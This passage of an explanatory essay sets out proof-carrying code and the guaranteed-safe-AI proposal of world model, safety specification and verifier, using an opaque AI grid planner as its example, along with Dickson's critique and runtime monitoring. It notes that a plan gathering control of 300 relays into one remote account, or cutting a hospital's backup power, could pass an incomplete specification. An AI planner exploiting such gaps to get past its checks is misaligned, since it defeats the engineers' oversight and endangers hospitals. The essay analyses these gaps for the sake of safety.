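1. The owner publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read or change.
2. The stranger writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer reads the program and works out a logical statement that must hold if the program is safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof proves this statement. The program can then run at full speed, without further checks on the policy.

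The stranger can't use a proof about some other program, because the owner's computer works out what must be proved from the program it is about to run. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

The proof shows only that the program obeys the policy. A program that sorted all the traffic wrongly would still pass if it touched only the permitted memory. In Necula's example, the owner could accept this because a useless program does much less harm than one that takes over the machine.

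The engineers could ask the planner for a similar proof. They might begin with this policy, where "sources" counts the power supplies connected to a hospital:

for every hospital h and every hour t, sources(h, t) ≥ 1

Step 7,204 passes even though it disconnects one hospital's backup for a night, because the main supply is still connected and counts as one source. The engineers wanted the hospital to keep its power even if a supply failed, so they should have written ≥ 2. With this change, the checker rejects the plan. The checker also catches the problem with the mobile generator that two debaters argued over, even if nobody notices how the steps are connected, because the count falls to one as soon as the generator leaves for the pumping station.

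But the checker uses only the information in the plan and the network map. A generator with no fuel still counts as a source unless the policy mentions fuel. A plan whose 300 steps move the relays to one remote account would also pass. The engineers could easily forbid any account from controlling more than ten relays, but only if they had thought of that danger.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from programs to AI systems that affect the outside world. It needs three components:

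- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The planner could remain opaque. The engineers would need to understand the world model and the specification, and a checker would verify the proof. The proof might also concern probabilities, showing, for example, that the chance of a hospital losing power on a given night is at most 0.1%.

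Suppose a hospital has two transformers, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If the world model treats the failures as independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, well under the plan's limit of 0.1%. But both transformers are in a basement that floods one night in 200, and the model leaves out floods. The true chance is about 0.5%, five times the limit and about 50 times the figure in the proof, even though every step of the proof is valid.

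Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about the symbols in a model, and no proof can establish that the world behaves like the model. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have good enough models for the dangers people worry about most. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a reliable model of what it does in a human body.

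Plans that depend on people are at least as hard to model. Residents may ignore a request to save power, and a contractor may go bankrupt. The specification is also hard to write because, like Armstrong's standard for a good summary, it has to include what people care about.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an incomplete model is enough if it is cautious, allowing for a wide range of things that might happen, and the proof holds for all of them. In the example, the engineers may not know whether the two failures are related. A cautious model would allow any relationship, including one where both transformers always fail together. The highest possible chance of losing both is then 1%, which covers the floods, so the plan correctly fails the 0.1% limit.

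However, if the transformers were in separate buildings and their failures really were independent, the same cautious model would reject a safe plan. The engineers could avoid this by finding out where the transformers are, but they can't investigate every pair of parts in the grid. A model that was cautious enough would reject nearly every useful plan.

The proposal also allows monitoring after a plan begins. If the grid behaves in a way that should be impossible according to the model, the system can stop and return to a simpler arrangement that people already trust. This works if the first sign of trouble comes while the engineers can still reverse what they have done. The specification can also be limited to a few severe harms, so nobody has to define everything that makes a city good.

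These replies are convincing for part of the grid plan. Engineers understand electrical networks well, and they could write a cautious model of which supplies reach which hospitals. A proof could then cover all 10,000 steps, which no summary or sample could do. The replies are much weaker for the demand forecast, how contractors behave, or what someone might later do with a remote account.

A summariser could still help by explaining the specification and the world model instead of the plan. These might fill a few dozen pages, which the engineers could read themselves. They could also give the pages to people with no stake in the plan, such as the hospital's electricians, who know that the basement floods.
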